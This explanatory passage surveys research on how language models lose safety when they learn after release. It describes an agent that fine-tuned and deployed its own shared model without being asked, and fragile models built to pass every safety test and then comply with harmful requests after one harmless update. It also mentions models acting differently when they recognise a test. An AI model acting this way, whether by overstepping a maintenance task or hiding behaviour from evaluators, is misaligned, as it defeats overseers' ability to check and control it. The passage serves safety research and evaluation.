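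The table's columns are separate runs with different settings, so they don't show that longer training restores refusals. The learning rate was generally lower in the longer runs. The researchers had also chosen these settings to make a deliberate attack work, then reused them here. A company would choose settings that improve its model's answers, and those could do either less or more damage. For the two large models, the researchers reused settings from smaller ones without tuning them, so some of the apparent resistance may come from poorly suited settings.

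Other requests gave different results. On 48 requests about drugs, explosives and weapons of mass destruction, Qwen3 32B's score rose from 10% to 25%, while Llama 3 70B's did not rise. Qwen3 8B's score went from 19% to 85% after one step, but was zero in the five-step and ten-step runs. Testers who each tried only one set of requests, or only one number of steps, could therefore reach very different conclusions about Qwen3 8B.

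The models also refused fewer harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Llama 3 8B refused 30% of such questions before the update and 10% after two steps on the question being asked. For this model, the update seems to have weakened refusals in general, including mistaken ones.

Antonelli and colleagues repeated the experiment through Tinker, a commercial service that trains models for its customers. Neither Qwen3 8B nor the much larger GPT-OSS 120B gave any harmful answers after training on the plain request. Tinker allows less control over the training, and the researchers had not tuned their settings for it. Qwen3 8B's safety training did weaken when they trained the model on their own machines, so the details of the training procedure matter.

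Deliberate manipulation is far more effective. When an attacker could choose the training material, average ASR@10 reached 95% with adapters, compared with 11% when the same material was only in a frozen model's prompt. So despite the equivalence between prompts and weight changes, training a model on a text can have a very different effect from putting that text in its prompt.

### Garbled answers

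Refusals are hard to measure after an update because a broken answer can be mistaken for a harmful one. A model that trains on a single short text can overfit, and may then repeat a phrase until it reaches its output limit, or agree to a request and write nothing further. Such an answer doesn't help anyone do harm, but a language model used as a judge may mark it as harmful if it opens by agreeing.

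Antonelli and colleagues tested their judge on 300 answers that people had labelled, and it was right 91% of the time. Then they added 50 garbled answers from their own experiments. The judge classified all 50 as harmful, and its accuracy fell to 78%. They estimate that uncorrected judging can overstate attack success by up to 13 percentage points.

They added a second judge that decides only whether an answer is genuine. Simple rules, such as looking for repeated phrases, caught 45 of the 50 garbled answers. A suitably prompted language model caught all 50 and rejected none of the genuine answers that the first judge had correctly called harmful. All the ASR@10 figures above include this correction.

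The correction counts a garbled answer as safe. That makes sense for measuring harm, but a low score after ten steps doesn't prove that the model still refuses, because it may have become too incoherent to help. Testers would need to report refusals and garbled answers separately to tell which happened.

The first judge also makes mistakes on ordinary answers, wrongly calling 21 of the 300 labelled answers harmful. Under ASR@10, one such mistake in ten tries makes the whole request count as a failure. The low scores before the updates suggest that the judge seldom makes this mistake on plain refusals. It could do so more often once a model starts giving evasive or half-finished answers, so differences of one or two requests in the table mean little.

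### Checking an update through perplexity

A company that runs the updates itself can also examine the changed model directly. Antonelli and colleagues propose that it keep a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the start of a compliant answer. Before and after an update, it measures the model's perplexity on those answers. If the perplexity falls, the update has made compliance more probable. The measure is

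d = (average fall in perplexity) / (standard deviation of the falls)

If perplexity falls by 4 on average and the standard deviation is 5, then d = 0.8. The company sets a threshold for each model, which ranged from 0.56 to 0.91 in the experiments, and flags the update when d exceeds it. It uses a second private set, of 100 maths questions, to measure how much the model has changed in general. The check needs only the old and new weights, so nobody has to read the user's data.

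The researchers tested the check on four of the smaller models. They used half of their training requests to set the thresholds and the other half for testing. The check flagged every manipulated update and raised false alarms on at most 2% of updates from harmless instructions and maths problems. The test included only about 50 manipulated updates per model, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

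The researchers say the method's weakness is that it depends on secrecy. An attacker who learned or guessed the private set's contents could probably get past the check, and the researchers left such attacks for later work. They also didn't try the check on models trained on a plain harmful request, where the change in behaviour is smaller and d might stay below the threshold.

The added computation would depend on how often a model updates. Running 200 examples through the old and new weights adds a lot of computation to a single chat request. For a product like Composer, which updates about five times a day, it would add very little, and it might reveal a small loss of refusals that a pass-or-fail test on sampled answers would miss.

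### Reinforcement learning by majority vote

Antonelli and colleagues reset the model after every request, but in test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) the updates build up over a stream of questions. The model answers each question many times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on AMC, a set of competition maths problems, from 24.0% to 37.7% without access to the correct answers.

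In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied how this method affects refusals. They tested two models for a workshop paper in January and five for a longer version in March. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and each run lasted at least 250 training steps. The harmful requests were jailbreaks, which are worded to get past a model's refusals, so failure rates were often high before training.

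Rewarding answers that match the majority vote should strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Suppose it refuses a request with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where training can change z. If most answers are refusals, the average reward is p, which rises with z at the rate p(1 − p). At p = 0.8, a step with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.16 to z, which raises the refusal rate to 82%. At p = 0.2, most answers comply, so the same kind of step lowers the refusal rate to 18%.

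The experiments partly support this. When Khattar and colleagues mixed jailbreaks into the maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of harmful answers fell from 36% to 2% on a set of prompts that it had mostly refused, an effect they call safety amplification. The rate rose from 82% to 94% on a set that it had mostly answered, which they call harmfulness amplification.

However, the second effect is much less well supported than the first. In the main comparison across the five models, the rise from 82% to 94% is the only increase. Llama 3 8B went from 90% to 88% on the same set. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave harmful answers to 74% of these requests before training and to none afterward, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

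The likely reason is that the software counts votes by comparing only the last word or symbol of each answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 17 of 64 answers are refusals with the same ending, and the other 47 each end differently, the refusals win with just over a quarter of the votes. Khattar and colleagues give this as the reason safety amplification was generally stronger, and it could also explain the Qwen2.5-0.5B result. If so, TTRL strengthens the most common ending, which may not belong to the most common kind of behaviour.

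Adding jailbreaks to the training stream also lowered accuracy in maths, which ended below the level reached by TTRL on maths alone for every combination of model and jailbreak set. Llama 3.2-3B improved from 22.0% to 31.5% with maths alone, but finished between 18% and 22% with jailbreaks in the stream. Llama 3 8B fell to zero in one case. In the logs, models fell back on stock phrases, and one often declared that a problem was a classic and the answer was 0. Some of the apparent gain in safety may come from this damage, since a model that gives few useful answers of any kind may also give few harmful ones.

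For a product without an attacker, the runs on harmless material are more informative. Training on maths alone barely changed refusals in most cases. Across five models and three sets of jailbreaks, the rate of harmful answers changed by between −6 and +2 percentage points, except in one case where it fell by 30. Then the researchers added 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The table shows the share of jailbreaks in one set that each model answered harmfully.

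| Model | Before training | After maths and ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 9% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 3% |

All five models became less safe. The rise for Qwen2.5-1.5B is within the range its score varied over during training on maths alone, and the rise for Llama 3 8B is hardly larger than that range. The other three rises are too large to dismiss. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward taught the models to follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. Their result fits what Qi and colleagues found with harmless fine-tuning in 2023, and a general-purpose assistant receives ordinary instructions far more often than competition maths problems.

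The set-up limits how far these findings apply elsewhere. The researchers turned off a penalty that is commonly used to keep a model's answers close to the original model's. A company could also train its model only on questions with checkable answers. In a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a filter that gave no reward unless the winning answer was a number prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of accuracy, but it failed against prompts designed to exploit the reward.

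### Agents that train themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how learning affects safety in several agents designed to keep what they learn. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model invents programming tasks, tries to solve them, and trains on the results. The training data contains no harmful requests and nothing from users. The models still gave fewer safe responses after this training.

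The researchers also ran the process themselves for 200 steps on two models of 7 billion parameters, measuring safety every 10 steps. The scores fluctuated but clearly trended downward, which is closer to the steady loss in the Composer arithmetic than to random changes that cancel out. Some of these models were base models, which have had little training in refusal, so their decline is weaker evidence of how well a finished product would hold up.

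An agent that operates a computer refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself on tasks built around its own recent failures. Afterwards it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the sites. Shao and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting.

Text memory can do as much damage as a weight update. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B write down strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights were the same in both tests, so an evaluation of the frozen model without the notes would have greatly overestimated how often the agent refuses when it has them.

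In all these systems, a person had decided that the agent should learn, but the security company Irregular found that an agent may make that decision itself. In September 2026, Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* described an experiment in which the same open-weight model powered both an application that translated plain English into a made-up query language and the coding agent that maintained the application. At first, the application got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect results and asked it to make the system handle the queries properly.

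The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it without being told to train anything, and put the new version into service. The application and every future copy of the agent then ran on the new weights. Irregular also showed that such updates could remove a refusal the model had learned, and could store sensitive information that the model later repeated without access to the source.

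Irregular had given the agent everything it needed, including the weights, training tools and permission to deploy. Agents were less likely to propose training when the application's own code offered a clear fix, and even capable ones did not reliably complete the whole update. Still, the request was ordinary software maintenance. A company that runs an open-weight model this way could wrongly believe that its weights were frozen. Requiring separate approval for training and for deployment would prevent this mistake, because each can be a normal engineering task and the harm comes from letting an agent do both freely.

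### Size, steps and resets

Larger models' safety declined less when they trained on a single request. This is weak evidence about the large models in current products, because it comes from two models with borrowed settings, and one of them became less safe on a different set of requests. Size also gave less protection against longer training. One system Shao and colleagues tested used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and its safety declined after it trained on planning tasks it had generated.

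The number of training steps is a poor predictor of how much safety a model loses. One step on one request made three of the Qwen models less safe, while 250 steps on maths problems left most models about as safe as before. A developer's promise to keep updates small or few would therefore give little assurance about refusals, unless it limited how much the model's behaviour could change.

Most of the weight-update experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have changed their safety training since then, so a current model's safety training might survive these updates better. It might also survive them less well, if the model learns more from each example. The experiments take little compute to repeat, and a developer could run them on a model with an inner loop before releasing it.

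If the weights were reset after each request, such a test would be quite informative, and testers who ran it with the training switched on would have found the rise from 4% to 17%.

Without a reset, the result also depends on the mix of future requests. Khattar and colleagues used the same models and update rule in their two harmless runs, but refusals stayed stable in one and weakened in the other because of 50 ordinary instructions. Testing again after each update removes the need to predict that mix, but an impossibility theorem limits what these tests can certify if they examine only the model's answers.

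## A proof that testing answers cannot certify an updated model

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every possible question before a gradient step, even though one remains safe after the step and the other gives forbidden answers. Testers who see only the answers before the step therefore cannot tell the two models apart, however many questions they ask. If the model is frozen, asking more questions can usually reduce the doubt that a test leaves.

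### Alignment before and after an update

The proof needs an exact meaning for "safe". Bakman and colleagues start with a set O of forbidden pairs. Each pair (x, y) consists of an input and an answer that the model must not give to it, such as a request for help with a bomb and a working set of instructions. The set can be infinite. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if it gives none of these answers:

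f(x; θ) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

Let V be the data for an update, and let θ' be the weights after one gradient step on V with step size η. The model is robust to V if it remains aligned after this step for every value of η. This includes a step size of zero, which leaves the weights unchanged, so a robust model must be aligned before the update. Robustness to one step is a minimal requirement, since most real updates take many steps.

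This definition is too strict in one respect, because it includes enormous steps that would wreck any model. The proof doesn't depend on those steps, since it produces a failure at whatever step size the developer intends to use.

The first theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild conditions. It has two parts:

1. A statically aligned model need not be robust to V.
2. No test that sees only the model's answers can certify that it is robust to V, even with unlimited questions.

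In symbols, suppose that f is aligned and robust to V, and choose any forbidden pair (x₀, τ). Then there is a model g with

g(x) = f(x) for every input x, but g⁺(x₀) = τ

where g⁺ is g after one step on V. The second part of the theorem follows immediately. Only f deserves the certificate, but any test of answers gives the same result for both, so a test that passes f must also pass g. The data in V can be entirely harmless and have nothing to do with the forbidden question.

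### Same answers, different gradients

The smallest example is a model with two weights applied in sequence, f(x) = w₂w₁x. Suppose the update trains on one data point, x = 1, with correct answer y = 0.9, using the loss ½(f − y)² and a step size of 0.1.

If both weights are 1, the model's answer is 1, which is 0.1 too high. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, their product is still 1, so the model gives the same answer to every input. But the gradient for each weight is the error times the *other* weight, so it is 0.1 for both weights in the first model, and 0.01 for w₁ and 1 for w₂ in the second.

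| | Weights before | Answer before | Weights after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| Unbalanced | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

The balanced model moves slightly towards the right answer, but the unbalanced model's second weight becomes 0, and from then on it answers 0 to every input.

In a real layer the weights form matrices, but the same trick works. Take any invertible matrix A, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect. Then

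W₂W₁ = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)

The two sides compute the same function from different weights, so a gradient step changes them differently. Before anyone applied this to safety, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) showed that two networks differing only by such a rescaling can compute very different functions after a single update.

The two-weight model can only overshoot. The update asks for a lower answer, and the unbalanced model goes far too low. To hide a chosen answer to a different question, a network needs at least two hidden numbers between its layers. Suppose the input is a pair (x₁, x₂), and the network calculates

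u = x₁ − 1000x₂ and v = 1000x₂

and outputs u + v. The two large terms cancel, so the output is always x₁. An ordinary network could compute the same function by simply ignoring x₂.

Now take one step on the input (1, 0), again with the right answer 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. For this input u is 1 and v is 0, so the step lowers the output weight on u from 1 to 0.99 and leaves the one on v alone. It also lowers the effect of x₁ on both hidden numbers by 0.01. For the input (1, 1), the large terms no longer cancel:

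0.99 × (−999.01) + 999.99 = 10.97

After the same step, the ordinary network gives 0.98 for the same input. On (1, 0), the input it trained on, the rigged network gives a reasonable 0.97, so a developer who checked the update on its own training data would see nothing wrong. Replacing 1000 with s makes the output for (1, 1) equal to 0.97 + 0.01s, so whoever builds the network can choose s to produce any answer.

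Bakman and colleagues apply this idea to a network's last linear layer, which they rewrite as two layers, with all earlier layers frozen. They prove that a suitable A exists for any target τ if the model makes some error on V. Without an error, the gradient would be zero. Two more conditions exclude coincidences in which the forbidden input lines up exactly with the update data or is exactly at right angles to it.

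The proof covers only a single numerical output, squared error and plain gradient descent, a much simpler setting than training a chatbot, though the researchers say it extends to many other losses. Exact twins also exist among Transformers. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) notes that attention depends on the query and key matrices only through their product. Multiplying one by c and dividing the other by c leaves every output unchanged but multiplies their gradients by 1/c and c. In trained text classifiers, such rescaling made the estimated effect of a gradient step on the product 10 to 23 times as large without changing any predictions. Kim did not study safety, but the result shows that the mechanism is not limited to toy networks.

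### Language models that fail after one step

The proof shows that fragile models exist but does not provide a working language model that is fragile. Bakman and colleagues therefore made some by training rather than by choosing a matrix A. They started from two open-weight chat models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and trained versions to behave well with their current weights but badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset of general tasks. They then gave the ordinary and fragile versions the same updates and compared them.

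The table shows results on AdvBench, whose harmful requests the researchers kept out of training. The score is the share of answers that another language model rated safe. Each row is a separate one-step update.

| Data for the update | Llama | Fragile Llama | Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| The 32 Alpaca instructions | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
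| Other Alpaca instructions | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| Instructions from Dolly, a similar dataset | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

Before any update, the fragile Mistral scored higher than the ordinary one on this test. A customer relying on the score would have chosen the model that would fail after one harmless update step.

On two other collections of harmful requests, the fragile models answered unsafely about half the time after the step. A second judge rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the fragile Llama's score on AdvBench rose from 1.3 to 4.6. A 5 means the model carried out the request in full, so garbled answers can't explain the increase.

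The researchers hid other kinds of behaviour too. One version of Llama answered 55% of trivia questions correctly before the step and 6% after it, because it had begun to lie. Another was supposed to have forgotten facts about invented authors. It revealed none of these facts before the step and all of them afterwards, while its scores on ordinary factual questions hardly changed.

In the proof, the builder of the fragile model needs to know V and the step size, because the choice of A depends on both. The experiments suggest that the danger remains without this exact knowledge, which matters because nobody knows in advance exactly what users will write. The fragile models usually failed after updates on other instructions too. One fragile Llama, built for a single step size, failed at every tested step size up to ten times larger. It also stayed unsafe through longer training. After 200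 steps on harmless instructions, its AdvBench score was 0.19 with the original data and 0.32 with new data, far below its starting score of 0.954.

The effect mostly vanished when the update used mathematics problems, which look very different from general instructions. But when the researchers built a fragile Llama for a step ten times larger, one update on mathematics raised its harmfulness rating from 1.0 to 4.9, while the ordinary Llama stayed at about 1.1. With a step ten times smaller than in the table, they failed to build a convincing fragile model. Their attempt scored 0.54 on AdvBench before the update and 0.53 after it.

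The theorem concerns exact twins, but the fragile models' answers differ from the originals', so a thorough enough test might find a question that distinguishes them. Bakman and colleagues reply that for any fixed benchmark, a builder could add its questions to the training and make the model answer them properly. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this, but the fragile models passed tests whose questions they had never seen, so secrecy alone is weak protection.

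### How much a model can hide

The second theorem concerns quantity. Bakman and colleagues define a model's amount of misalignment as the number of forbidden pairs it produces:

H(f) = number of pairs (x, y) in O with f(x) = y

An aligned model has H(f) = 0. Suppose that the two rewritten layers have h hidden numbers between them, and choose m forbidden pairs (x₁, τ₁), …, (xₘ, τₘ), where m is at most h − 1. Again under mild conditions, there is a model g with

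g(x) = f(x) for every input x, but g⁺(xⱼ) = τⱼ for all m pairs

A network with 1,000 hidden numbers could therefore hide 999 forbidden answers and release them all in one step. The limit grows in proportion to h, provided the layer's input also grows, so static alignment alone does not limit how many forbidden answers might appear after an update. This is essentially because each forbidden answer adds one equation that A must satisfy, and a wider layer gives A more entries, which are the unknowns in those equations.

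To test this on a language model, the researchers trained adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 on Llama-3.2-3B. Doubling an adapter's rank doubles the number of weights that training can change. They trained each one to hide random strings, each with 16 tokens of input and 10 of output. A string counted as hidden if the model gave the output a probability of at most 10% before a harmless step and at least 90% after it. The largest number of strings an adapter could hide rose roughly in line with its rank.

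Bakman and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models can hide more, but the evidence is indirect because they varied the adapter and kept the same underlying model. Random strings are also an odd measure of danger. They are useful because no string is easier to learn than another, but each one has to be stored separately. The fragile models in the main experiments complied with harmful requests that had never appeared in their training, so a general tendency to comply probably takes much less capacity than a long list of separate answers, and even a small adapter might have room for it.

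### What the theorem does not show

Neither theorem is evidence that a particular model is fragile. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility commonly arises in ordinary training, and they leave open whether it ever does. They think milder forms may occur, such as failures after many harmless updates. The loss of refusals that other researchers have measured in ordinary models fits that description.

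There is some reason to expect training to avoid the unbalanced weights in the two-weight example. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that, in several common kinds of network, training with extremely small steps keeps the difference between neighbouring layers' squared sizes constant. In the example, that difference is w₁² − w₂², which is 0 for the balanced model and 99.99 for the unbalanced one. Developers normally start with small weights of similar size in each layer, so training should keep the layers roughly balanced. The proof doesn't cover Transformers or the larger steps developers use in practice.

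Measurements on finished models also support this. Kim calculated the rescaling factors needed to balance paired matrices in eight public models, and all were between 0.84 and 1.08. The unbalanced model in the example would need a factor of 10. However, Kim's models were mostly small ones for classifying text or images, and balanced sizes don't rule out other kinds of fragility. The rigged network with the two cancelling terms still behaves badly after its layers are balanced, and its answer to (1, 1) then goes to about −19 instead of 10.97.

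A fragile model is therefore more plausible as sabotage than as an accident. Someone could publish open weights that pass every test and wait for users to fine-tune them. Bakman and colleagues note that Gloaguen and colleagues had demonstrated a similar attack, in which seemingly harmless fine-tuning activates dormant behaviour. A developer who trained a model from the start and kept good records of the training has evidence against sabotage that an outside tester lacks, and can reasonably be more confident than the theorem alone would justify. That extra confidence comes from knowing the model's history, since tests of its answers do nothing to rule out a fragile twin.

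The theorem also assumes that the tester can't look inside the model. Anyone who could see the rigged network's weights would notice the two enormous terms at once. The trained fragile models may be much harder to recognise, because nobody chose their weights by a simple rule. Bakman and colleagues call for tests that use the weights but do not provide one.

### Updating a copy and testing it

A more direct approach is to copy the model, update the copy and test the result. The theorem does not rule this out. In a two-page summary of their work, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification must examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. Testing an updated copy examines the last of these, and testers need not see the weights if the developer runs the update for them.

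Such a trial tests the update it applies as well as any other test of a snapshot would. A release gate runs this kind of trial on the real update, so the theorem does little to undermine a gate like Cursor's, whose weaknesses are statistical. The theorem matters much more for a product that changes its weights between answers or keeps separate weights for each user, because most of those updates reach people untested.

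TTT-E2E with a reset is an intermediate case. Nobody tests each update, but a trial that gives the model a long document and then asks a dangerous question already tests the model after an update.

A trial can mislead if it uses the wrong update. Suppose a tester tries the unbalanced two-weight model with a step size of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The answer moves from 1 to 0.99, closer to the right answer of 0.9, so the model appears to be learning well. Similarly, a tester who updated the fragile Llama on mathematics problems would have seen a safety score of 0.923 and could have approved a model whose score falls to 0.085 after a step on ordinary instructions.

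Random changes to the weights are a poor substitute for the real update. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), aligned models usually tolerate small random changes, then lose their safety abruptly once the changes pass a certain size. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses tests with random noise to derive a lower bound on safety, and the bound depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. But a gradient step moves the weights in a specific direction, and in a fragile model somebody has arranged for that direction to be the harmful one.

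Repeating the same update can also give different results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on harmless instructions and tested 150 checkpoints. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the same model with the same data and settings scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. A single trial may therefore understate how harmful an update can make a model.

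If testers can draw their trial updates at random from the data that will feed the real ones, the arithmetic for a release gate applies to updates as well as requests. If they train a fresh copy of the released model on each of 60 batches and every copy passes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such batches would make the model fail the test. At Composer's pace, a 5% failure rate would still mean a bad update about every four days. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, each with its own training run and full set of safety tests. That is feasible for a one-step update on a short text but very expensive for a product that trains on billions of tokens at a time.

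Developers can also use trials to look for the worst update instead of a typical one. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that this version was less capable overall in these areas than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The trial is much better evidence about misuse than a test of the released weights alone, because anyone with the weights can retrain them. But it covers only two subjects and the training methods OpenAI had at the time, and a better method might have made the model more capable.

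Searching for the worst case therefore shows that an update can be at least as bad as the worst one found, but seldom rules out a worse one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers consider a distribution of modified versions, and cautions that standard tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst case. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common framework for stress-testing models' safety under fine-tuning and other tampering. The length of the training matters as well as its content. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) found that defences against harmful fine-tuning mostly wore off when the same training continued for longer.

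The number of successive updates is an even greater difficulty for a product that keeps them. A trial on the released weights covers only the first update, because each later one builds on those before it. If future batches came in only ten kinds, testers could try all ten possible first updates in an afternoon. But after ten updates, or about two days of use at Composer's pace, there would be ten billion possible sequences.

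## A proposal to test the course of learning instead of one snapshot

Nobody can test ten billion sequences of updates, but testing a sample of them might show how a model usually ends up behaving. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed basing evaluations of continually learning systems on such samples, a method called trajectory-centred evaluation. Testers would let copies of a system learn through long stretches of simulated use and track each copy's trajectory, meaning the path of changes in its behaviour. Their paper argues for the method but contains no experiments.

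### A profile that moves

Everything that a system carries over from one exchange to the next makes up its state, z. The state can include weights, saved notes and the text of the current conversation. Each exchange turns it into a new state:

z′ = U(z, x, y, r)

Here x is the input, y is the system's answer (which depends on z), r is any feedback on the answer, and U is the update rule.

The state is too large and too specific to one system to be much use in an evaluation, and most of its numbers don't correspond to any recognisable behaviour. Psychologists describe people by their traits, because nobody can describe a person's conduct by listing their genes and past experiences. Pacchiardi and colleagues similarly describe a system by a behavioural profile, b, made up of capabilities and propensities. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning many steps ahead or helping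 with chemical synthesis, and propensities are what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or admitting mistakes. A trajectory is the sequence of profiles b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, where b₀ is the profile at release.

Some dangers don't show up in a profile. A system that memorises a customer's billing record may reveal it to someone else, even if none of the system's general traits change. New tools and permissions can also make the same traits more dangerous. Testers would have to check for these dangers separately.

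A profile needs to cover many traits because training on one can change others. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models to show one trait at a time and measured the effect on the rest of a list of 24. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which a test of cooperation alone would have missed.

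### A tutor in simulated school terms

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to find out which profiles a system can reach, and how likely it is to reach each one in ordinary use or under attack. They call this landscape characterisation. It requires a sandbox, a closed environment where copies of the system can learn over many sessions without affecting real users.

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release a school tutor that updates a separate adapter for each pupil after every lesson. Testers make 200 copies of the tutor and pair each one with a pupil simulated by another language model for three terms of 12 weeks.

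The testers vary what the tutors experience. Some pupils follow a script, which lets testers give the same lessons in different orders and compare the results. A script can also contain an attack, such as the proposal's example of a long series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken a model's refusals. Other pupils react to the tutor. For example, a pupil who received a finished answer yesterday asks for another today. In a third group of runs, the tutor chooses the next exercise itself.

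Feedback can also vary, coming from test scores, the simulated pupil's ratings, or the tutor's own review of the lesson. A tutor that learns from ratings may find that pupils prefer finished answers to hints.

Every four weeks, the testers copy each tutor, switch off learning in the copy, and test it. The original then carries on from where it stopped, so it never learns from the tests. The table shows what they might find for one tutor at the end of each term.

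| | Release | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains algebra correctly | 82% | 88% | 91% | 92% |
| Explains biology correctly | 80% | 79% | 72% | 64% |
| Hands over finished homework | 5% | 9% | 21% | 48% |
| Refuses dangerous chemistry requests | 99% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

This pupil mostly studied algebra. The tutor got better at algebra but worse at everything else, so a company that tracked only algebra would miss the decline.

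Each figure needs a margin of error. If the testers use 400 homework requests at each pause, a rise from 5% to 7% could easily be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that, when it detects no change, gives the size of the change it could have missed.

Pausing more often shows each run in more detail, but it doesn't add runs. Ten tests on each of 200 tutors produce 2,000 profiles from only 200 runs. If none of the 200 ends badly, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such runs would. Even if the simulated pupils were perfectly realistic, that limit would still allow about 15,000 bad tutors among a million real pupils.

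Researchers already use parts of this method. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents that improve themselves, freezes an agent at each evaluation point, clears its temporary state and tests the snapshot. It also checks how much the agent retains from earlier tasks. Like the benchmark from Asawa and colleagues, it measures ability.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) applies the idea to safety by tracking how often agents carry out harmful household tasks as they accumulate experience in a text memory. Memories of carrying out tasks made the agents less safe. Agents with memories of refusing stayed safest but also completed fewer harmless tasks. This supports testing agents in a sandbox with different kinds of experience, since an average over all kinds of use would hide the difference.

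A sandbox also has to be realistic enough that the system doesn't recognise it as a test. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a system may behave strategically if it recognises the evaluation. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute based partly on 25 expert interviews, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) say such behaviour already threatens the validity of some audits. A tutor that recognised simulated pupils might learn differently from them than from real children.

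### Forecasting where one copy is heading

After release, the company can't keep stopping a million tutors for a full set of tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose predictive monitors. A monitor takes a system's current state and some of its upcoming inputs, and estimates

P(bₜ₊ₕ is undesirable | zₜ, upcoming inputs)

The horizon, h, is how far ahead the monitor forecasts. Each sandbox run contains earlier states, the lessons that followed and the profiles that testers later measured. The monitor trains on these runs to predict the later profiles from the earlier states and lessons. Testers hold out some complete runs to check its forecasts.

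At the end of the first term, a forecast might give a 65% chance that the tutor in the table will hand over finished homework more than 30% of the time by the end of the year. The company could then stop using the pupil's ratings as feedback, or reset the adapter. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 65% of forecasts made at 65% come true. A monitor should also report when a trajectory is becoming harder to predict, or when the inputs look like an attack.

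Recent experiments give some idea of how hard such forecasts are. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. Machine-learning researchers looked at 64 datasets, which ranged in how surprising their effects were, and predicted which behaviour each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier language model was right 86% of the time, so automated monitors may do much better than human reviewers.

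Hunter and colleagues gave forecasters the harder task of predicting how training on each trait would shift all the others. They scored the forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guesswork. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.35 without seeing any results, while a forecast that simply used the results of the same training on other models scored 0.71. This favours the proposal's design, in which a monitor learns from measured runs instead of relying on a model's judgement.

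Forecasts can also get the direction of a change right and its size badly wrong. *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026) tests a method that estimates a behaviour change before training. In one case, the forecast was 23.2% and the rate after training was 63.4%. If the company's alarm were set at 30%, that forecast would not have triggered it.

In all of these experiments, the forecast covered a single round of training. A tutor's monitor would have to forecast across hundreds of lessons. It would also have to predict the pupil's questions, which depend on how the tutor has changed.

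### Small differences that grow

A monitor can only work if similar states usually have similar futures. In a chaotic system, they don't. A small initial difference δ₀ between two states grows, on average, as

δₜ = δ₀e^(λt)

until it is about as large as differences in that system can get. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and in a chaotic system it is positive.

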